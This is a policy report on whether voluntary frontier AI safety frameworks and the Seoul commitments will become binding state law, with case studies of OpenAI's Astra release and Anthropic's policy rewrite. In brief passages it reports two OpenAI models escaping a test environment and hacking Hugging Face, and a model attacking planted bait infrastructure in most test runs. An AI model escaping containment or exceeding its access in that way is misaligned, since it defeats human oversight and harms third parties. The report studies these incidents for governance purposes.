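# Will voluntary AI safety frameworks become binding state obligations?

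## Safety frameworks and the question of their future

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a company that builds highly capable AI models sets out which severe risks it tests for, when it considers a risk too high, and what it then does. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their own. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with advice from a panel of experts from over 30 countries and international organisations, found that twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025. It also found that most of this risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write parts of it into law.

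Companies write their own AI safety frameworks and can revise them. Since the first frameworks appeared, people in government, industry and research have disagreed about whether states will make these commitments legally binding and enforce them, or continue to let companies write, revise and police their own rules.

### Frontier models and severe risks

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about biology and operate a computer, whereas older systems did one job. Developers make such a model by running very large amounts of data through a network of simple processing units and adjusting the strength of the connections between them. These strengths are recorded as numbers called weights. Anyone who obtains a copy of the weights can run the model and undo the restrictions its developer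 trained into it, so frameworks address theft as well as misuse by customers.

The companies in Seoul defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, according to the copy of their commitments in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). A model can therefore drop out of the category simply because its competitors improve. Laws usually rely on the amount of computation used in training, which is easier to measure. Bengio and colleagues warn that this measure may be becoming a less reliable guide to capability, because developers now also improve models by letting them compute for longer while they answer, and a count of training computation misses that.

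The frameworks focus mainly on three dangers. One is that AI models could help people make biological and chemical weapons. Few people have the expertise to make these weapons, and even fewer want to. Holden Karnofsky argued in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, that a model able to stand in for a human expert adviser would remove much of the protection this scarcity provides. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

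The second danger is cyberattacks, because a model can search software for flaws and write the code that exploits them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) treats this as a documented problem, since models have already found and exploited previously unknown flaws and entered outside databases without permission.

Loss of control, finally, means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this. A few months later, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (2026). This was a small instance of the same kind of failure, though well short of a permanent loss of control.

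The frameworks mostly don't cover fraud, bias or unemployment. Karnofsky's reason for roughly this scope is that advance commitments suit dangers a developer can prevent before release, while harms that build up over many small incidents may be easier to handle by monitoring and responding to them.

### Threshold, test and safeguard

Most of the early frameworks centre on an if-then commitment. If a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability, called the capability threshold, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and must delay release or further development until they are.

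Karnofsky, who had helped to develop the idea in 2023, gives the example of a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, and no relevant expertise. A model crosses the threshold if it could coach that person well enough to give an attempt at making and releasing a catastrophic weapon a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 percent. The developer may then release the model only in a form that reliably prevents determined users from extracting such advice, and it must store the weights so securely that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot do both should neither release the model nor keep it, which in practice probably means pausing development once the warning signs appear.

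Testing is the hard part because nobody can run the obvious experiment, which would be to give novices a laboratory and the model and count how many produced a weapon. Researchers can approximate it by setting laboratory tasks that use a harmless substitute for the dangerous agent, or by recording human experts as they advise novices and checking whether the model gives comparable answers. Asking the model written questions about biology and chemistry takes the fewest resources.

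The quick tests are easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them is unlikely to give competent advice on weapons, while a model that does well may or may not be able to. The tests worked tolerably well while models did badly. By early 2026, however, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. The company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, though the results did not establish that it was high either. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results remained ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they end. The company applied the stricter safeguards anyway, but a less cautious one could have defended the opposite choice with the same results. Any state that wants to enforce a capability threshold faces the same difficulty.

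### One commitment from test to decision

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, went through the whole sequence in August and September 2026 with a model named Astra. Its Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open up new ones. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only the goal.

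After a few days of testing, OpenAI announced on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and placed automatic monitors on all agentic use of the model.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes further tests. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tried it on a hardened browser, and it built an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer when the browser opened a prepared file. On 1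 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold.

The safeguards had to cover both malicious users and the model acting on its own. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, against 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard tasks and planted bait to see whether they would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the problem. Sol did so in 56 percent of runs without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI judged the risk sufficiently reduced and released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release, which initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

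The commitment does seem to have changed what OpenAI did, since the company held back parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the protections. Some of the delay, however, came from a two-week halt to certain training in response to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI also wrote the threshold itself, chose the tests, and decided that a refusal rate of 91.5 percent, together with its other protections, was enough.

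Security professionals who spoke to Infosecurity Magazine in August mostly welcomed the pause, but two objected for different reasons. John Strand, the owner of Black Hills Information Security, said that AI companies had called for safeguards for more than a year without adopting them and needed real outside oversight. Nick Mo of Ridge Security Technology said that attackers already use freely downloadable models with similar abilities, and that limits on legitimate customers therefore mainly make defence harder. Mo's objection would also apply to a law that covered only some developers.

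### From the first frameworks to Seoul

The White House collected voluntary safety pledges from leading AI companies in July 2023. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect on 19 September, according to the company's version history. In November the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), prepared for the summit, recommended much the same method, "responsible capability scaling", in which companies set risk thresholds in advance and commit to specific measures at each. Four developers agreed at Bletchley to let outsiders test models before release. But Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a report from late April 2024 that three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute the promised access. OpenAI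 published its framework in December 2023. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* followed on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit opened.

On 21 May 2024 Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists sixteen signatories, including Amazon, Microsoft, China's Zhipu.ai and the United Arab Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed frontier AI safety policies. The other signatories promised to publish theirs before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and more companies later signed the commitments.

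The companies have revised their early frameworks. Google DeepMind's had reached version 3.1 by April 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July. Anthropic's rewrite in February altered even its commitment to pause development. Williams and Freund examine this change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026).

### Law or self-governance

Some who welcomed the Seoul commitments saw them as a step toward regulation. In the government's press release, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them, and Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the signatory xAI, called them a foundation for domestic regulation. Karnofsky gave the fullest account of how this might happen in September 2024, though more as an example than as a forecast. Voluntary commitments would serve as prototypes, letting companies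 find out which tests and safeguards were practical. Standards bodies and auditors would turn the workable ones into common practice, and policymakers would then make them compulsory, "imaginably as soon as two or so years from now".

Karnofsky did not expect promises alone to be enough. Large commercial opportunities would tempt companies to race ahead, and because capabilities become cheaper to build over time, developers that had promised nothing would eventually reach them too. He argued that, in the long run, states should regulate developers more strictly than developers would regulate themselves.

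There are also respectable arguments for the opposite expectation, that self-governance will last. Much of the relevant knowledge sits inside the companies, and models improve from month to month, while a major law takes years to draft and pass. A statute that fixed the thresholds and tests of 2023 would have included some that Anthropic later found too ambiguous to settle the matter. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes this case in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) for an accord that President Trump and six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by their boards. Cato favors the accord because it can adapt as the technology changes, and because a public promise may still give the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, grounds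 to punish a company that breaks it. Trump described the accord as "morally binding", but the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* (2026) points out that it creates no penalties and names no supervising agency. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (2026), took the accord as a sign that the United States would stay with self-regulation.

Self-governance could also persist without anyone being persuaded of its merits. Anthropic had hoped that policies like its own would become voluntary industry standards or inform laws. In February 2026 it wrote that governments had moved slowly on safety and shifted their attention to competitiveness and growth.

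The outcome can also be mixed, as it already is in the United States. Federal safeguards are largely voluntary, but since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish their frameworks and report critical incidents (Tam, *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, 2026). Ziosi and colleagues describe California's approach as "trust but verify", in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and public bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws.

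A state can make some parts of a framework mandatory and leave the rest to the company. It might require a company like OpenAI to publish its threshold for dangerous hacking ability and report serious incidents, but let the company decide where to set the threshold and whether a refusal rate of 91.5 percent is good enough. The company would then be legally required to maintain a framework but largely free to decide what it contains. Whether that counts as a binding safety obligation depends on what "binding" means.

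## What makes a safety rule binding

The word "binding" can refer to a rule's legal status, its clarity, or the presence of someone who can enforce it. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) separates these meanings to compare international agreements, and its three dimensions apply nearly as well to promises made by companies. Obligation means the rule legally commits those it covers, so that the general rules and procedures of law apply to their conduct. Precision means the rule defines unambiguously what they must, may or must not do. Delegation means third parties, such as courts or agencies, have authority to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes about it and sometimes add to it.

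A rule can score high on one dimension and low on another. A US statute that caps emissions of a pollutant scores high on all three, because it is legally binding, its requirements are unambiguous, and agencies and courts apply it. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise, but the parties delegated almost no authority to anyone. The Helsinki Final Act, a 1975 accord on security in Europe, is moderately precise, but its signatories explicitly declined to make it legally binding.

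Abbott and colleagues deliberately excluded strictness and compliance from the definition. A declaration without legal force can have the same content as a treaty, and a voluntary promise can be stricter than a law. For example, OpenAI's promise to hold back a model with Critical capability until safeguards are ready is much stricter than a statute that merely requires the company to publish a document, but only the statute creates a legal obligation.

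### Vague rules and outside judges

A vague rule can still work if someone independent interprets it. A ban on reckless driving leaves a court to decide what counts as reckless, whereas a speed limit of 50 miles per hour settles most cases in advance. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, is vague in this way, and courts have decided case by case what it prohibits. Few international agreements have such courts, so the parties to a vague agreement mostly interpret it themselves.

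According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, safety frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds common in aviation and nuclear power, and no standardised external audits check whether developers comply. OpenAI was interpreting its own standard when it judged Astra safe enough to release.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses three conditions of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens: a competent body must be able to observe the conduct, require the actor to justify it, and impose consequences. Rost judges that the US Food and Drug Administration meets all three for medical devices that use AI. It reviews the evidence before sale, its advisory committees provide a forum for debate, and it can order a recall or withdraw a product's authorisation. Of the six arrangements Rost compared, he rated the voluntary commitments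 of frontier developers as having the weakest institutional design. These are one analyst's judgments, but a voluntary framework does lack a body with the power to punish a breach.

### Who can change a rule, and what a breach costs

The three dimensions are not enough when whoever writes a rule also has to follow it. Abbott and colleagues discuss a related problem with exit clauses. Most arms control treaties let a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and leaving that judgement to the party softens the obligation. A company with a voluntary framework doesn't need an exit clause, because it can replace the framework's text.

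Companies often change their safety commitments, and readers can easily miss the changes. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced individual commitments through twelve revisions of safety frameworks by seven developers. Of 306 substantive changes to existing commitments, 230, or 75 percent, weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it into another document or a non-binding section. The developers also added 173 new commitments, so the figure doesn't show that the frameworks became weaker overall. Where developers published an account of a revision, they did not identify 64 percent of the substantive changes. The share falls to 30 percent if mentioning the general kind of commitment affected counts as identifying the change. Language models did much of the coding and Zhu was the only human coder, so the exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern.

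The penalty for a breach also matters. A company acting only on self-interest will compare the gain from breaking a rule with the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) conclude in *Management-Based Regulation* that regulation working through firms' own planning succeeds only if the government can make this expected penalty large enough, either by detecting more violations or by punishing them more harshly. If the penalty is trivial, the rule remains law but works more like a fee.

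In this report, a safety rule is binding if the law requires the developer to follow it and the developer cannot end that obligation by changing its own documents. How strongly it binds depends on how precise it is, whether an outside body can judge compliance, and whether the developer is likely to lose more than it gains by breaking it.

### From self-regulation to state control

Under self-regulation, a company or an industry writes, changes and enforces its own rules. The Seoul commitments are self-regulation, although governments announced them. The usual argument for self-regulation is that companies know more than inspectors do, and the criminologist John Braithwaite found good evidence of this in the drug industry. His *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982) describes an Australian plant where three company inspectors arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for more than a week. The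 government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew the date. But companies were not willing to regulate themselves just because they were better able to. Braithwaite expected that they would commonly ignore recommendations that would cost them money beyond the short term.

Co-regulation gives the state a larger role. The law sets the goal, industry helps write the detailed rules, and the state can enforce them. Britain regulated financial services roughly this way in the 1980s, when professional associations made and policed most of the rules and the state could rewrite them.

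Under Braithwaite's proposal, enforced self-regulation, the state compels each firm to write rules for its own circumstances. After citizens' groups have had a chance to comment, an agency approves the rules or sends them back as too weak. It may approve only rules that meet minimum standards set by the legislature. The firm pays for an internal compliance group, whose director must tell the agency whenever management overrules the group. A director who fails to do so commits a crime. Breaking the approved rules is punishable by law.

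This approach is attractive because its rules can be both specific and enforceable. Braithwaite's example is accounting, where many countries required "true and fair" accounts and then struggled to convict anyone, because every defendant could find an expert to defend its methods. If a company had written down its own method in advance, a departure from it would be easy to prove. A safety framework that names a test and a safeguard could be enforced in the same way. Braithwaite recognised that companies and regulators might reach cosy agreements in private, and did not want every rule to be negotiable. Braithwaite argued that the limit on coal dust in mines, for instance, should be national, and that a mine that could not meet it should close.

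Coglianese and Lazer contrast management-based regulation, which leaves more decisions to the firm, with rules that prescribe a technology or a result. A management-based rule requires the firm to plan: to identify hazards, choose controls, monitor them and correct failures. This approach makes most sense when regulators cannot easily measure results and when firms differ from one another or change quickly. Both conditions hold for frontier AI, where even developers often cannot establish through their own tests how dangerous a model is.

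Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, apply the idea to AI. They argue that fixed limits require a regulator to know in advance which designs and outcomes are acceptable, and that AI has too many uses and changes too fast for this. They would instead require companies to monitor their systems throughout development and use. They accept specific rules for well-understood risks, such as how a chatbot must respond to a request for instructions on self-harm. This exception may be larger than it looks, because safety frameworks concentrate on a few specified dangers. Someone could accept the argument against fixed limits for AI in general and still want a fixed limit on AI help with biological weapons.

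Whether a required plan changes a firm's behaviour depends partly on whether the plan serves the firm's interests. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but does not require them to carry out the plans. Coglianese and Lazer cite a survey in which about 80 percent of facilities had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. The state designed the scheme to find reductions that made economic sense for the firms. US food safety rules require meat and poultry processors to follow their plans, because contamination is hard to trace to a particular plant and the firms have too little reason to prevent it on their own. An AI safeguard that delays a profitable release is more like the food safety case.

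### Four kinds of duty

The laws that now apply to frontier developers, or that legislators have proposed, impose four kinds of duty, and one statute can combine several.

A disclosure duty requires a developer to publish a safety framework but lets the developer choose its content. Coglianese and Lazer would count this as an elementary form of management-based regulation if it is meant to change how managers behave, and not only to inform the public.

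An adherence duty requires a developer to do what it promised in its published framework. This resembles enforced self-regulation, but on its own it lacks the official approval and minimum standards that Braithwaite relied on to keep companies from writing lax rules. An adherence duty can also discourage ambitious promises. Coglianese and Lazer illustrate the problem with a firm that has a 10 percent chance of finding, through planning, a change that saves it $1 million. The firm will plan if planning costs less than the $100,000 it expects to gain. Suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that planning uncovers a measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator would then make the firm spend $2 million on it. The firm now expects to lose $100,000 by planning, so it has a reason not to plan. If an AI company can be fined for breaking its promises but no rules govern what it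 must promise, it has a similar reason to promise little.

A process duty requires steps that the state specifies, such as a risk assessment, an incident report or an outside audit. Most management-based regulation consists of duties like these.

Under a risk-limit duty, a developer may develop or release a model only if an authority approves it or it meets a limit set by the state.

These duties differ in how precautionary they are. A precautionary duty requires steps that reduce a risk, such as a test, a safeguard or a delay, before anyone has proved harm. (This is separate from the precautionary principle in law.) The clearest case is a risk-limit duty that requires the developer to show that its model is safe enough. If the authority must first prove the model dangerous, the developer remains free to release it when the results are ambiguous. When results are as ambiguous as those of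 Anthropic's biology tests, the burden of proof could decide whether the model is released.

Process duties are precautionary when they require steps before release that bear on the risk, such as a mandatory assessment. Incident reporting begins only after something has gone wrong, although the reports may prevent a repetition. An adherence duty is as precautionary as the framework it enforces. It requires caution if the company has promised to add safeguards whenever it cannot rule out a danger, but not if the company has promised to act only on proven harm. A disclosure duty is not precautionary in itself, since a company could comply by publishing a plan to wait and see.

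### A worked example: Tarn releases a model

A hypothetical developer, Tarn, promises in its framework not to release a model that could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon unless two safeguards are in place: a filter that outside testers have tried and failed to defeat, and storage for the model's weights that a terrorist group could not realistically break into. Tarn's own tests show that its newest model could give such help. The filter isn't finished, a competitor is about to launch, and Tarn releases the model anyway. So far nobody has used it to hurt anyone.

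In another version of the story, the day before the release, Tarn replaces the two safeguards in its framework with a promise of "safeguards that Tarn considers appropriate".

| Law in force | Tarn breaks its published promise | Tarn rewrites the promise the day before |
|---|---|---|
| No AI safety law | A broken promise, without a breach of any safety law | The current text contains no promise to break |
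| Disclosure duty | No breach, because Tarn published a framework | Tarn must publish the new text, perhaps with reasons |
| Adherence duty | A breach, if a regulator can prove it | Probably no breach, unless the law restricts changes |
| Process duty | A breach only if Tarn skipped a required step | Same result as without the rewrite |
| Risk-limit duty | A breach if the model exceeds the state's limit or lacks approval | Same result as without the rewrite |

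Without an AI safety law, critics can shame Tarn, and its customers and staff can leave. General law on deception or negligence might also apply. A disclosure duty adds little on the day of release, but it ensures that critics have a text to compare with Tarn's conduct.

The regulator may have trouble enforcing the adherence duty, even though it looks strong in the table. Tarn could argue that its test results were ambiguous, or that a half-finished filter counted as a filter. California's law, for example, provides for fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. Suppose Tarn expects a 50 percent chance of paying the full $1 million, and waiting for the filter would cost it $20 million in sales. The expected fine is $500,000, so breaking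 the law would be much cheaper for Tarn than waiting.

The rewrite is worse for the regulator, because a duty to follow a framework normally applies to its current text. Tarn has a legal duty to keep its promises, but by the definition above the promise about the filter was never binding, since Tarn could remove it overnight. A duty to explain the change may come too late, since Zhu notes that California allows thirty days for the justification, and the model could be on sale during that time. Braithwaite's scheme would have required an agency to approve the new sentence first. A legislature could also impose a waiting period, or hold Tarn to the version in force when it began testing the model.

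Under a process duty, Tarn could hire an auditor, receive a report that the filter is inadequate, file the report and go ahead. This would be legal unless the law also required Tarn to act on what it learned. The US food rules include such a requirement, but the Massachusetts chemicals law does not. Enforcement also depends on inspectors' expertise. Coglianese and Lazer cite a 2002 report by Congress's audit office that found food inspectors typically lacked the technical expertise to evaluate companies' plans. AI developers' plans would be harder to evaluate.

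Only the risk-limit duty can forbid the release regardless of what Tarn has written or how carefully it has followed procedure. But the state has to choose a limit and find a test that shows whether a model exceeds it. An approval requirement partly avoids this difficulty because Tarn must persuade the authority before the release, but an authority that demanded certainty could keep useful models off the market for a long time.

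### A test for convergence

A company framework, a statute and a diplomatic declaration can all contain the same sentence about testing models before release, so similar wording can mislead readers about what the law requires. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) identified 94 requirements that used the word "must", and most of them were outside hard law, in documents such as guidance and codes of practice. Half of the jurisdictions had no binding AI instrument of their own. France and Germany could rely on EU law, but Japan, Switzerland, Kenya and several others had no hard law that covered general-purpose AI.

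Convergence therefore needs a definition strict enough that the answer could be no. A voluntary commitment, such as testing for biological risk before release, has converged with state obligation if three conditions hold. First, at least two major jurisdictions legally require frontier developers to do it. Second, an outside body in each of them can find a breach and impose a penalty that a developer would care about. Third, no developer can escape the requirement by editing its own framework. The minimum of two is somewhat arbitrary, but a single law reflects only one legislature's decision.

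A joint declaration by twenty governments endorsing the Seoul commitments would not meet this test, because it would not create a legal obligation. If several states required developers to publish frameworks, their laws would converge on disclosure but not on the safeguards the frameworks describe. Tarn could comply with all of those laws and still release its model. The test would also not be met if one state required an audit and another required official approval, even if both called their laws "frontier safety" acts.

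Some non-binding or loosely worded rules become binding or more precise over time. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was legally binding but mostly general, and two years later the Montreal Protocol added precise rules. Abbott and colleagues treat this as one possible path among several. The rules on whaling stayed at about the same level of legalization while their content changed, and exchange rates became less subject to rules when countries gave up fixed rates. AI safety law could likewise stall or be reversed, for instance if a legislature repealed a duty before anyone had enforced it. Until a regulator brings a case, developers can only guess at the consequences of a breach, even under a well-drafted statute.

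## What companies promised in Seoul, delivered and rewrote

None of the Seoul commitments is binding in the sense defined above. The text, which AGORA reproduces in full, describes them as voluntary, appoints nobody to judge compliance and sets no penalty for a breach. In May 2024 Computer Weekly asked the British technology department whether voluntary promises were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones. The department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves". Still, parts of the text are strict, and because every signatory accepted the same wording, outsiders can compare what the companies promised with what they have since published and done.

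### Eight commitments under three outcomes

The first five commitments concern how a company manages risk. Under commitment I, it promises to assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment should consider what the model can do, where people will use it, how well the safeguards work and, as appropriate, the results of outside evaluations.

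Under Commitment II, each company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and monitors how close its models are to them. It should consult trusted parties, including its home government where appropriate, explain how it chose the thresholds, and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk. According to a note at the end, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but companies can define thresholds by capability, estimated risk, the safeguards in place or other factors. Two companies can therefore both comply while measuring different things.

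Under Commitment III, companies explain how they will choose and apply safeguards, such as changes to a model's behaviour and security for unreleased weights.

Commitment IV is the strictest. A company continues to develop or release a model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below its own thresholds. "In the extreme", if no safeguards can achieve this, it does not develop or deploy the model at all. This rule would be a risk-limit duty if a state imposed it and set the threshold itself. In Seoul, the companies kept the power to set the thresholds and to judge whether a model exceeds them. Commitment V adds that they will keep investing in their ability to meet these commitments and take account of emerging standards.

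The second outcome, accountability, has only one commitment, VI. In it, the companies promise to follow the first five and to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to do so.

The third outcome is transparency. Under commitment VII, companies agree to tell the public how they are implementing the other commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should share the details they withhold with trusted parties, including their home governments, as appropriate. Under commitment VIII, they agree to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public help assess the risks of their models, whether their framework is adequate and whether they follow it. A company could meet commitment VIII by explaining that no outsiders take part.

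The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in the eight commitments. A separate sentence allows companies to change their approaches to all eight, as long as they announce the changes and explain why. The only deadline was for each company to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

### Who published a framework

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and four joined later. By December 2025, METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, included safety frameworks from twelve of the twenty.

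| | First sixteen signatories | Four later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something related | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Published no framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM had summarised its existing governance practices but had not addressed severe risks in a framework, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Some of the other companies were late. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR's list of frameworks still had none from Nvidia, and one of those listed was only a draft.

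None of the three Chinese signatories (Zhipu.ai, 01.AI and MiniMax) had published a framework by December 2025, and neither had France's Mistral. Some of the companies without a framework could argue that the commitments cover only frontier models and that they don't have one. The Seoul text doesn't make clear whether such a company still has to publish a framework.

Publication was also only part of what the companies had promised. On 19 February 2025 The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, announced the results of its Seoul Commitment Tracker, which compared the sixteen original signatories' actions with their commitments. It concluded that most had fallen short on at least one component, including Mistral, Meta and xAI. This was one advocacy group's reading, published little more than a week after the summit, and it is better evidence of gaps in the documents than of how the companies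 behaved.

### Scores for conduct and for promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests conduct more directly, using an older set of promises. It scores sixteen companies on the eight commitments that the White House began collecting in July 2023. Both these commitments and the Seoul text's list of good practices include having people attack models to find weaknesses, securing model weights, and providing ways to identify AI-generated images and sound.

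Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original. The commitment on societal risks, for example, became four questions, including whether the company advances AI safety research and whether it takes steps to protect children. For each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, they looked for evidence in material the companies had released by the end of 2024. A company scored a point if this material showed that it had done what it promised.

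The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent and Apple lowest with 13 percent, although Apple had signed only in July 2024, a year after the first group. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores, all at least 60 percent. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

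A zero meant that the researchers had found no adequate public evidence, which doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Companies have good reasons to keep the details of their defences against theft private, and only one of the eight commitments required them to report publicly. Wang and colleagues also note that the commitment on weights doesn't suit companies that mostly don't develop models. The 17 percent therefore probably understates how well companies protect their weights, though nobody outside the companies can tell by how much. It could also overstate their protection, because a company's own account was enough to earn a point. The scores also don't show whether companies changed anything because of the pledge. Wang and colleagues recommend that, six months after making such commitments, companies publish what they did for each one.

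*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* is the most detailed assessment of the frameworks that followed Seoul. Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent and Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

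Several of the gaps match specific Seoul commitments. Commitment II called for thresholds that someone could check, but every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often used words like "severe" without a measurable condition. Commitment IV called for explicit processes once a model reaches a threshold, but most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final say. Under commitment VI the companies had promised to assign responsibilities, yet the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. Most also scored near zero on looking for dangers not identified in advance.

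The scoring is strict, and one of the SaferAI researchers helped write the standard it is based on. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in a field this young. But inexperience doesn't fully explain the scores, since a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. The gap was widest for risk governance, where the median was 20 percent and a company that combined the best existing practices would score 75 percent. It is hard to attribute this gap to technical difficulty, because companies could copy much of risk governance from other industries without waiting for better science.

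These scores measure only what companies have written. A company may be more or less cautious in practice than its score suggests.

The newest rating is the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, from July 2026, by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the EU approached. It also found that the frameworks had "weak teeth", since they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority over decisions. SaferAI had identified much the same weaknesses seven months earlier. The timing of the updates suggests that the approaching laws prompted some of the new text, though the companies might have updated their frameworks anyway.

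### Anthropic withdraws its commitment to pause

Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so its February 2026 rewrite mattered beyond the company. Until then, Anthropic had publicly promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards were not ready, it would have to pause.

The old policy already contained an escape clause, which Williams and Freund trace through its versions. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, of October 2024, had a much broader clause in a footnote. If another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards and would then press the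 US government to act. Many readers thought the commitment to pause was firm, and according to Williams and Freund, Anthropic did not correct them.

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. If a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic still promises to maintain at least its existing protections, including filters, restricted access and security controls. The stronger measures for later models are now mostly recommendations to the industry, including security good enough to stop state-level attackers from stealing a model's weights.

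Anthropic's main stated reason was that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In its announcement, Anthropic added that it could not achieve some of the later safeguards alone. It cited a report in which RAND, a research institute, described the report's highest security level as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community. Anthropic wrote that it could have defined the later safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

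Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to find that a model had crossed a threshold, because that finding would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

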